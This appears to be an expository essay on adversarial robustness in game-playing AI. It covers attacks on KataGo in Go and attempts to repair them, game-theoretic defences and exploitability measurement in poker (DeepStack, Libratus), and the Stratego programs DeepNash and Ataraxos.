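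The inference assumes that no weakness that opponents can reliably exploit will survive, and this premise failed in Go. Go meets the other premises about as well as any game could. The programs' victories reflected real strength, their ratings kept rising, and people kept paying for training.

KataGo was public from 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly as an opponent and a teacher. They knew of other faults in Go programs, such as errors in a complicated opening called the flying dagger, and developers had dealt with those. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did in 2022.

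Ratings could not have revealed KataGo's weakness with rings of stones. Suppose that rings decide one game in a thousand and that KataGo loses all of those games. Its win rate against an equally strong opponent would drop from 50 percent to no lower than 49.9, a difference of less than one Elo point. Self-play was also unlikely to reveal the weakness. Setting the trap means giving up most of the board, and a copy of KataGo that misjudges its own rings will also misjudge its opponent's, so it has no reason to attack them.

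More training of the usual kind did not remove the flaw. When KataGo played without search, the attack worked against a network from about a quarter of the way through its training and also against the strongest network, which came three-quarters of the training later. A larger and newer network, the last before Wu added ring positions, lost all 50 games at 200 visits per move. A much earlier and weaker network held up better against the mature attack. The team suspects that it understood rings no better but played more cautiously when it was ahead, and that some of those cautious moves happened to save its stones.

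For those three years, KataGo beat people as reliably as it would have without the flaw. A 2019 prediction that no human would beat it in an even game the following year would almost certainly have been right, but only because nobody yet knew how to exploit the flaw.

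## Attempts to repair the weakness in Go programs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, did not begin training the program against the ring attack until December 2022. Before then, nobody could tell whether the weakness was too fundamental for more training or search of the same kind to remove, or had lasted because nobody had tried to remove it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by attacking Wu's repaired networks and trying two repairs of their own.

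Go looked like a favourable setting for defending an AI system against attack. KataGo already plays far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in principle a program doesn't have to play worse to become harder to exploit. The defence is also easy to explain to a novice. In most of the ring attacks that the team studied, KataGo could have defended by capturing the stones inside the ring before the attacker captured the ring.

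### Practice games with rings

To repair the weakness, Wu started some of KataGo's training games against itself from hand-written positions with the ring attack already under way. At first, these were 0.08 percent of the games. Wu added more positions as online players found other versions of the attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Judging by the totals on KataGo's training site, roughly 20,000 to 75,000 games had started this way by May 2024.

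The original attacker, which had won 97 percent of its games, stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then resumed its training against a repaired May 2023 network, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues did the same with the December 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions for a year. Their attacker won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that the repair had left fewer ring positions for it to exploit.

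In February 2024 Wu added this attacker's positions to KataGo's training, and the attacker then won only 3 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. The team responded with an attacker that built a larger, oblong ring. It won 75 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. If ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, 65,536 take roughly 25 seconds, an ordinary thinking time in a serious game. The attacker was still improving when the team stopped training it, because games against KataGo at that search depth had come to require a lot of computation.

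Tseng and colleagues state the result more starkly in their introduction, saying that a retrained attacker won 92 percent of games using 8 percent of the defence's compute. They give no search setting for that figure, and the win rates above depend heavily on that setting.

The comparison of computing effort also needs care, because in their detailed accounts the researchers compare an attacker's training with all the training that ever went into the network. The May 2024 network had taken about 41,500 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor) and its attacker about 3,700, or 9 percent. But most of the attacker's total came from earlier attackers that it built on, and the new training took only 293. KataGo used about 18,400 GPU-days between the start of the repair and May 2024. If 0.3 percent of that went into games that began with rings, the repair itself took about 55 GPU-days,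 less than the attack that defeated it.

### The gift attack

KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. To encourage exploration, the team started another attacker from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to build rings. This attacker found what the team calls the gift attack.

KataGo plays an unnecessary move that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. A dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

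This mistake is odd because KataGo had trained under the rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. The network probably learned to ignore the rule because similar shapes come up in normal games, where the rule almost never matters.

The gift attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network when the network searched with 512 visits. The team estimates that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits. The attacker had used 6 percent as much compute as KataGo. Its win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,000 visits, because the damage follows within a few moves of the gift and a deeper search finds it.

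Pelrine managed the attack only when KataGo did not search. When it searched with 256 or 512 visits, he failed repeatedly. For the attack to work, KataGo has to value that part of the board enough to play there, but not search it so thoroughly that it finds the danger. The attacking program can probably meet both conditions because it can consult KataGo's network, which a person cannot do during a game.

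Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the flaw predates his repair. No one had exploited it, just as no one had exploited the ring before 2022. After he added gift positions to the training, the attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only attacks that somebody knows. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the search for new ones, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker. In each round they trained the defender, which played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When its results stopped improving, they froze it and resumed training the attacker against it.

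At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it continued to beat all the earlier attackers. But the defenders rarely reached 100 percent, even though the attackers were weak players following a crude plan.

The team trained the ninth attacker further against the final defender. This attacker used 26 percent of the defender's compute and won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The team also trained a new attacker without access to the intermediate defenders, since a real outsider would see only the finished program. The new attacker used less than 5 percent of the defender's compute and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits.

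This attacker exploited a normally sound habit. Go players often connect stones with a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays one of the two points between the pairs, the player takes the other and stays connected. The attacker let the defender build a large ring that included several of these joints, then threatened to split one. The defender made the usual reply, which filled the ring's last liberty, and lost the whole ring. It could instead have captured one of the many stones the attacker had left exposed.

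At 4,096 visits, the same attacker won only 4 percent of games. Another new attacker, which passed on its first few moves, won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but only 5 percent at 4,096. The final defender was still vulnerable at higher visit counts, where the ninth attacker often beat it.

The defender also became weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66 percent of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from. Wu is less willing to give up normal playing strength, which is one reason he uses a much smaller share of ring positions.

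### Replacing the network

Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its network is convolutional. The team tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The team estimates that this program was slightly stronger than the best human at 65,536 visits. With about that much search, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other largely because it misplayed the flying dagger opening. The team did not have the practice positions that Wu had used to correct the same fault in KataGo.

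The original attacker won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and he found this the easiest of the attacks he tried by hand.

The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. This is evidence against the explanation that its 16 layers were too few to take in a whole ring, because it should then have coped better on small boards. The team also built a ring on an 11-by-11 board in a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the program gave White an 80 percent chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2 percent, which was about right. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

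*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025), from Academia Sinica in Taiwan, reports more success with a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers had the original attacker play 30 games from each of 24 openings in which a ring was already forming. The attack succeeded in 70 percent of games against a purely convolutional network and 24 percent against the hybrid. This is an improvement, but the researchers did not retrain the attacker. Wu's repair had stopped the same attacker completely, but retrained attackers still beat it.

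### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and suspect self-play, which was used to train all the vulnerable programs they discuss. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, and copies that misjudge rings are unlikely to attack them. Training can therefore settle on a way of judging groups that works in normal games but fails badly on rings.

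The flying dagger result fits this hypothesis, since a second self-play program developed one of KataGo's old weaknesses when nobody supplied the missing positions. But Ju and colleagues tested networks trained on a million games between strong human players, not on self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games. Some of those losses may reflect general weakness, because the network was small and the games began with the ring in place. Still, they suggest that a network can acquire the flaw without self-play, perhaps because rings are rare in human games too.

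The rarity of ring positions in training doesn't fully explain the weakness either. By 2024 KataGo had practised on tens of thousands of ring positions, and the nine-round defenders had played nearly a fifth of their new training games against ring attackers. Both still lost to slightly different rings.

Ring fights vary in many ways, such as whether the ring contains an eye and whether the stones inside it are alive. Ten such yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations, and any one attacker tends to settle on a few that work. People manage with a general rule about capturing the inner stones in time. The networks seem to learn something closer to a list of cases. If so, the problem is in how they generalise as well as in what they practise on.

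A direct test would train two programs with the same network and the same compute, one by plain self-play and the other in a league with exploiters, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar. Researchers would then use equal compute to attack each. If the league-trained program took many times more compute to beat, self-play would be the likely cause. If both took about the same amount, the networks would be the more likely cause. Training an attacker against a network that has learned only from human games, such as those of Ju and colleagues, would take less compute. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying league-like methods but did not test any.

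### What the repairs achieved

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply. Before them, the original attacker won 72 percent of games even when KataGo used ten million visits. The best attacker against the May 2024 network won 56 percent when KataGo used less than a hundredth as many visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary on FAR AI's website, describes attacks on the December 2023 network as "harder to execute" and the network's defences as incomplete.

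Defending against a known attack also took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. An active developer can therefore answer each new attack with a fraction of the compute needed to find it. Once the developer stops updating the program, the attacker has the advantage, because an attack that works will keep working for as long as people use that version.

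The repairs did less to stop a skilled human. Pelrine studied the new attackers' games and then played the December 2023 network without computer help. To copy the attack that won 65 percent of games, he had to prepare several features of the position in the right order, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits. His winning move also served another natural purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger to its ring. The attack with the larger, oblong ring was much easier, and he won with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

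### Five tests of a fundamental weakness

These experiments suggest testing whether any weakness in a game-playing system survives more ordinary training, more search, retraining aimed at the weakness, and a new type of network. They also suggest comparing the computing power needed to develop an attack with that needed to train the system.

A test of retraining must include a retrained attacker, because otherwise any system that has memorised the answer to one attack will pass. For search, Tseng and colleagues provide a yardstick based on how much extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. A program that needs more than this to beat a much weaker player is using its search inefficiently against that player, as all the repaired programs did against their strongest attackers.

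For cost, one can define

R = C_attack / C_system,

where C_system is the compute that went into the system and C_attack is the least compute that can train an attacker to win half its games. R should not exceed 1, since spending as much as the developer did could produce an equal player, which would win half its games. A low value means that attacks are cheap. Experiments can only set an upper limit, because somebody may always find a cheaper attack. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, R is at most 0.09.

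| Test | Ring weakness | Gift weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More ordinary training | Grew as the transformer and a convolutional control became stronger | Present in older KataGo networks and still there in December 2023 |
| More search | Attacker still won 56% at 65,536 visits | Attacker's win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,000 visits |
| Targeted retraining | Stopped known attackers, but a retrained one won 75% at 4,096 visits | Stopped the known attacker; the team did not report retraining it |
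| New type of network | Retrained attacker won 78% against the transformer | KataGo's gift attacker never beat the transformer |
| Attacker's share of the network's compute | 9% | 6% |

By these tests, the ring weakness was fundamental in the programs of 2022 to 2024. The gift weakness was easier to exploit, but it was not fundamental, because a moderate amount of search removes it. Ease of attack is therefore poor evidence on its own that a weakness is fundamental, since it shows only how easily someone can find the flaw. The other tests show how hard the flaw is to remove.

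Calling the weakness "fundamental" does not mean it is permanent. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might fully protect a Go program, but that finding those attacks takes a lot of resources. They suggest developing more efficient ways to generate attacks, or letting the program keep learning while attackers practise against it.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

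KataGo's developers have continued to work on its weaknesses. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network that competitive users trained privately in late 2024. According to the page, this network may lack some fixes for "blind spot" errors, because training to fix them was continuing through 2025. The same page describes Go networks generally as weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races, which include many ring fights.

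KataGo has also changed its type of network, to transformers. On 29 July 2026, a week after Shin Jin-seo's match, its developers released the first official version that supports them, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. Self-play began switching to transformers in late August. The strongest network on the training site is now a transformer that has learned from about 6.5 billion positions, about 50% more than the May 2024 network. In September the developers wrote that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

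None of these update notes mentions ring attacks. The reported gains in strength don't show whether the new networks can resist them, because the site rates its networks only by their games against other KataGo networks. The earlier transformer gives reason to doubt that the new design alone fixes the weakness, but that model was much smaller and was trained without ring positions.

It is also unclear whether people can still use the trick against the current version. Shin's match is a hint that it is at least not easy. Even with a large prize at stake, he asked for two stones and won by collecting territory instead of using the trick. But he may have had other reasons not to try it, and he was playing to win, not to test KataGo's weaknesses.

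Retraining the attacker against the new transformer would give a much clearer answer. The attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, which a university laboratory could manage. Beating the transformer might take more, since each game against a larger network takes more compute.

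## Poker and Stratego: limiting what opponents can exploit

Poker researchers have mostly tried to prevent weaknesses in advance by computing strategies that no opponent can beat on average, whereas KataGo's developer fixes weaknesses after somebody finds them. Game theory guarantees that such strategies exist for two-player games, even when the players hide their cards or pieces from each other.

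### A small bluffing game

In chess or Go, a perfect player could make the same move every time a position came up, since the opponent can see the whole board. But a poker player who always played the same cards the same way would soon reveal them to opponents, so poker players have to act partly at random. A small game shows how to work out how often to choose each action.

Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and Ben always holds a middle card. Ann can check or bet another chip. If she checks, they compare cards and the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Ben can either fold and give her the pot, or add a chip to call, and then they compare cards.

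With a high card Ann should always bet. She gains one chip if Ben folds and two if he calls, or 1 + c on average, where c is the probability that he calls. With a low card she loses one chip if she checks. If she bluffs, she gains one when Ben folds and loses two when he calls, for an average of 1 − 3c. If she bluffs with probability b, her average gain per hand is

½[(1 + c) − (1 − b) + b(1 − 3c)] = ½[c + b(2 − 3c)].

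Ben can hold Ann's average gain to zero by folding to every bet if she never bluffs, or by calling every bet if she always does. But if she bluffs a third of the time, c drops out of the formula and she gains an average of a third of a chip per hand whatever Ben does, even if he knows her rule. Ben can hold her to that amount, however often she bluffs, by calling two thirds of her bets.

This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this also limits how much each player can lose. If Ann keeps to her strategy, Ben cannot take more from her by changing his. Ann's seat has an advantage in this game, but if the two swap seats after each hand, a player who follows the equilibrium in both seats cannot lose on average.

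This protection limits how much Ann can gain from a weak opponent. If Ben folded to every bet, she could gain one chip per hand by always bluffing, three times her equilibrium gain. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a compromise called a restricted Nash response, which is the best strategy against an opponent who follows a predicted pattern with probability p and otherwise plays freely.

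### Why a third player breaks the guarantee

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from both others pays each of them a chip. If all three flip fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each breaks even on average. But if two of them switch to always choosing heads, the third, still flipping a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one chip per round. This is possible because equilibrium only means that no player can gain by switching alone.

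In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm give a related reason for studying two-player poker: at a larger table, players can collude, and a bad player's mistakes can make a mediocre player look strong. Equilibria are also harder to compute with more than two players. The problem is then PPAD-hard, according to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), so a fast general method probably does not exist. A program can still win without the guarantee, and Brown and Sandholm later built one that beat professionals at six-player poker.

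Dota 2 has ten players but only two sides, so in principle the guarantee would cover a team whose members share all their information and act as one player.

### Solving a smaller game

The main test for poker programs has been heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each receive two private cards, five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to compute an exact equilibrium.

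For years, developers instead solved a simplified version with about 10¹⁴ situations by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes. The program played this smaller game against itself and recorded how much it would have gained by choosing each action in the past, a quantity called regret. It chose high-regret actions more often, and its average strategy approached an equilibrium of the smaller game.

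The guarantee covers only that smaller game. If an opponent bets $101, the program may treat it as $100, which hardly matters, but a bet of $150 may be far from any size in the smaller game. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) explains that a poor grouping of hands also makes a program more exploitable, because it has to play all the hands in a group the same way.

### Local best response

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) measured how much an opponent could exploit these simplifications. A true best response is too large to compute for this game, so they used local best response, an attacker that looks only one action ahead.

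The attacker can query the target program's strategy. It starts by treating every private hand the target could hold as equally likely. Each time the target acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the target would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. When its own turn comes, it assumes that nobody will bet again after its next action. If there is no bet to match, the value of betting a chips into a pot of P is

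U(a) = fP + (1 − f)[w(P + a) − (1 − w)a],

where f is the chance that the target folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if the target calls. The attacker takes the action with the highest value.

Because the attacker plays legal poker, a true best response would win at least as much as the attacker does. The attacker's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the most the target can lose.

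Poker researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths per hand a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including those that placed second and third in 2016. In the settings that hurt them most, the programs lost between 3,302 and 5,062 thousandths per hand, more than four times the loss from folding every hand.

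The competition results did not show this, because less than 24 thousandths per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with one another. Act1, which finished third, lost less to the attacker than Slumbot, which finished second.

Most of the programs' losses came from grouping hands. The attacker won heavily even when limited to bet sizes the programs covered. Against a program that treated every hand separately but covered only a few bet sizes, the attacker lost 536 per hand under the same limit, but won 2,403 per hand when it could use other sizes.

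Local best response lost to that program with the restricted bets, but a true best response would have won 90 per hand. A program that beats local best response may therefore still be exploitable.

The figures also do not predict how much people could win. The attacker reads the target's exact probabilities, which no human can do at the table. The attacking program in Go similarly consults KataGo's network.

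### DeepStack

DeepStack works out a new strategy at every decision, starting from the actual cards and bets rather than a simplified game (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). It looks ahead a few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows.

Working out part of a poker game separately is risky, because the right play depends on which hands each side would have brought to that point. DeepStack therefore carries two lists forward: the probability that it would hold each possible hand, and a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each hand. It looks for a strategy that keeps the opponent within those limits. Moravčík and colleagues prove that the program's exploitability stays below

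k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the network's error, T is the number of rounds of calculation per decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes of its own, and this shortcut voids the proof.

The developers therefore ran local best response against DeepStack in four settings, and it lost in all of them, by 383 to 775 thousandths of a big blind per hand. DeepStack clearly lacks the large weaknesses that the same attacker exposed in the competition programs, but given what Lisý and Bowling found, it may still have other weaknesses.

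DeepStack also played 33 professionals in November and December 2016, using a fixed strategy, and won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm point out that the professionals did not specialise in the two-player game. Preparing the training examples for DeepStack's main networks took over 175 processor-years and half a year on one graphics processor, but during play it needed only one graphics card.

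### From Claudico to Libratus

Four specialists had already beaten Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, in April and May 2015. They played 80,000 hands over 13 days in a Pittsburgh casino and won by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Moravčík and colleagues cite the match as an example of how much luck affects poker, since even 80,000 hands may not be enough to distinguish players of clearly different skill.

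According to Communications of the ACM, Tuomas Sandholm and his students then scrapped Claudico and built a new program, Libratus. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists over 20 days. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of them individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the winnings as $1,766,250 in chips, which matches that margin with a big blind of $100.

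Twenty months had passed between the two matches. Libratus used the Bridges supercomputer both to compute its strategy and to play, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017). But computing power does not explain the whole improvement. Before the match, Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner. Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it used only its precomputed strategy, which is within the margin of error. It won by 63 thousandths when it also recalculated its strategy for the later rounds during play.

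Looking ahead in poker can make a program easier or harder to exploit, depending on the method. One shortcut is to solve the rest of a hand by assuming that the opponent has played as predicted so far, but an opponent who notices can play differently. In a test on a small poker game, this shortcut raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths per hand. A safer method, which ensures that the new strategy gives the opponent no more than the old one did, lowered it to about 10. In another small game, the shortcut worked better than the safer method.

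Dominance in poker has to mean a reliable profit over a long match, because luck affects short-term results too much for the chess standard of winning nearly every game. The significance level that Brown and Sandholm report implies that luck moves the result of a single hand by about 14 big blinds, while Libratus gained an average of 0.147 per hand. If hands are independent, Libratus would finish ahead of these players in only about 63 percent of 1,000-hand sessions, and would need roughly 50,000 hands to be 99 percent sure of finishing ahead.

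### Repairs overnight

Libratus mostly used its precomputed strategy in the first two betting rounds. That strategy covered many bet sizes, and the program rounded any other bet to a nearby size. The professionals could look for sizes where the rounding led to poor replies, then use those sizes again.

The four players' search for weaknesses determined where Libratus spent its computing time. Each night, it examined the opening-round bets they had used most that day and computed replies, giving priority to common sizes that were far from any it had already studied. By morning, it had added the replies that were ready.

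Libratus mainly computed equilibrium replies, which would hold up against anyone, rather than trying to copy or counter the players' habits, because a program that adapts to exploit one opponent's mistakes usually becomes exploitable itself.

A professional who found a profitable bet size against Libratus might have had only a day to use it, whereas the team that won ten games in a row in OpenAI's Arena played the same frozen copy every time. The Libratus match therefore shows that a system that keeps repairing itself can withstand 20 days of probing by experts. The professionals never played a frozen copy, so nobody knows how much the repairs added to its winning margin.

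This kind of repair suits a weakness whose form the developers know in advance. Libratus could automatically detect a missing bet size and compute a reply. KataGo could not detect its weakness with rings in this way, because it rated the positions as won.

### DeepNash

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are and the weaker one leaves the board. A poker opponent can hold any of 1,326 hands, while a Stratego opponent can start with any of more than 10³³ arrangements. The methods behind DeepStack and Libratus need too much computation when this much information is hidden.

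DeepMind's program DeepNash did not use search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate its training method with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary learning programs tend to keep cycling through strategies as each adapts to the other. DeepNash's method penalises each player for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes the learning settle. It then uses the resulting strategy as the new reference and repeats the process. In the matching pennies example, a player whose reference was 99.9 percent heads settled at 89.6 percent after one round. Further rounds converge on the equilibrium of 50 percent.

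In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, enough for third place. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this result overstated its strength. Most strong players had left the site, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games against visitors and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

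Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as close to an equilibrium and robust against exploitation, but they could not measure how close because computing a best response in Stratego is intractable. DeepNash also discards moves that its network gives a low probability. In poker, Brown and Sandholm found that discarding such moves helps against opponents who do not adapt, but makes a program more predictable and so easier to exploit.

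### Ataraxos

A little over three years after the Gravon test, a much cheaper program called Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player in history. Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues built at four American universities, won 15 of the 20 games, drew 4 and lost 1. At the world championship in August 2025, it won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

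The table applies the uniform prior of the earlier sections, counting a draw as half a win.

| Program and opponents | Record | Mean chance of winning | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash, Gravon players, 2022 | 42 wins in 50 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| DeepNash, championship visitors, 2023 | 19–9 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Ataraxos, Niemeijer, 2025 | 15–1, 4 draws | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Ataraxos, championship visitors, 2025 | 38–2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

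Niemeijer's games are the best evidence, even though they give a lower figure than the visitors' games. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Margins between top players are normally very small because good play involves so much risk and bluffing.

He had more practice against a related program for Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. In 50 games against a version without search, he won 21, lost 26 and drew three. He then played 50 games against a version that added search but kept the same opening arrangements, and he won 14, lost 31 and drew five. Practice evidently did not let him catch up, although the second version was also stronger.

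Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and used about 160 million practice games, compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion. Anyone extrapolating from DeepNash's training curve would have greatly overestimated the cost of beating the best humans.

Much of the saving came from controlling how fast the program learned. Early in training, it made large updates to its strategy and played very randomly, then gradually reduced both the size of the updates and the randomness. If the randomness fell too quickly, the program stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

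Ataraxos also searches during play. It guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out 1,000 short continuations, and moves its strategy slightly towards the choices that did best. When the developers removed the limit on how far the search could move the strategy, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached without search. The unrestricted search had learned to beat the program's own way of playing, which other opponents do not share.

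The developers report no attempt to train a program against Ataraxos. A person has little time to find a flaw in twenty games, and the attacker that beat KataGo needed about a million games. The code for Ataraxos is public, so anyone can try to train such a program.

### Measuring exploitability in 2026

Researchers can now measure exploitability exactly in games larger than the usual test cases, though still far smaller than Stratego. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) released tools for doing this in five games, including versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between about 6 million and 27 million situations a player can tell apart, and computing a best response takes less than two minutes.

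Using these tools, they compared learning methods over 7,000 training runs. Neither DeepNash's method nor one similar to AlphaStar's league did better than simple, general-purpose methods, including the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five. Simple self-play may therefore produce less exploitable strategies than many researchers thought, if developers tune it well and keep its play random enough. These games are too small to show whether the same holds in StarCraft II or Dota 2.

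For larger games, developers still rely mainly on matches. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs.

Long matches against people who can adapt are a better test. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) took seven days on four graphics processors to train a program to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Together, the two players still won 28 percent of their games against it.
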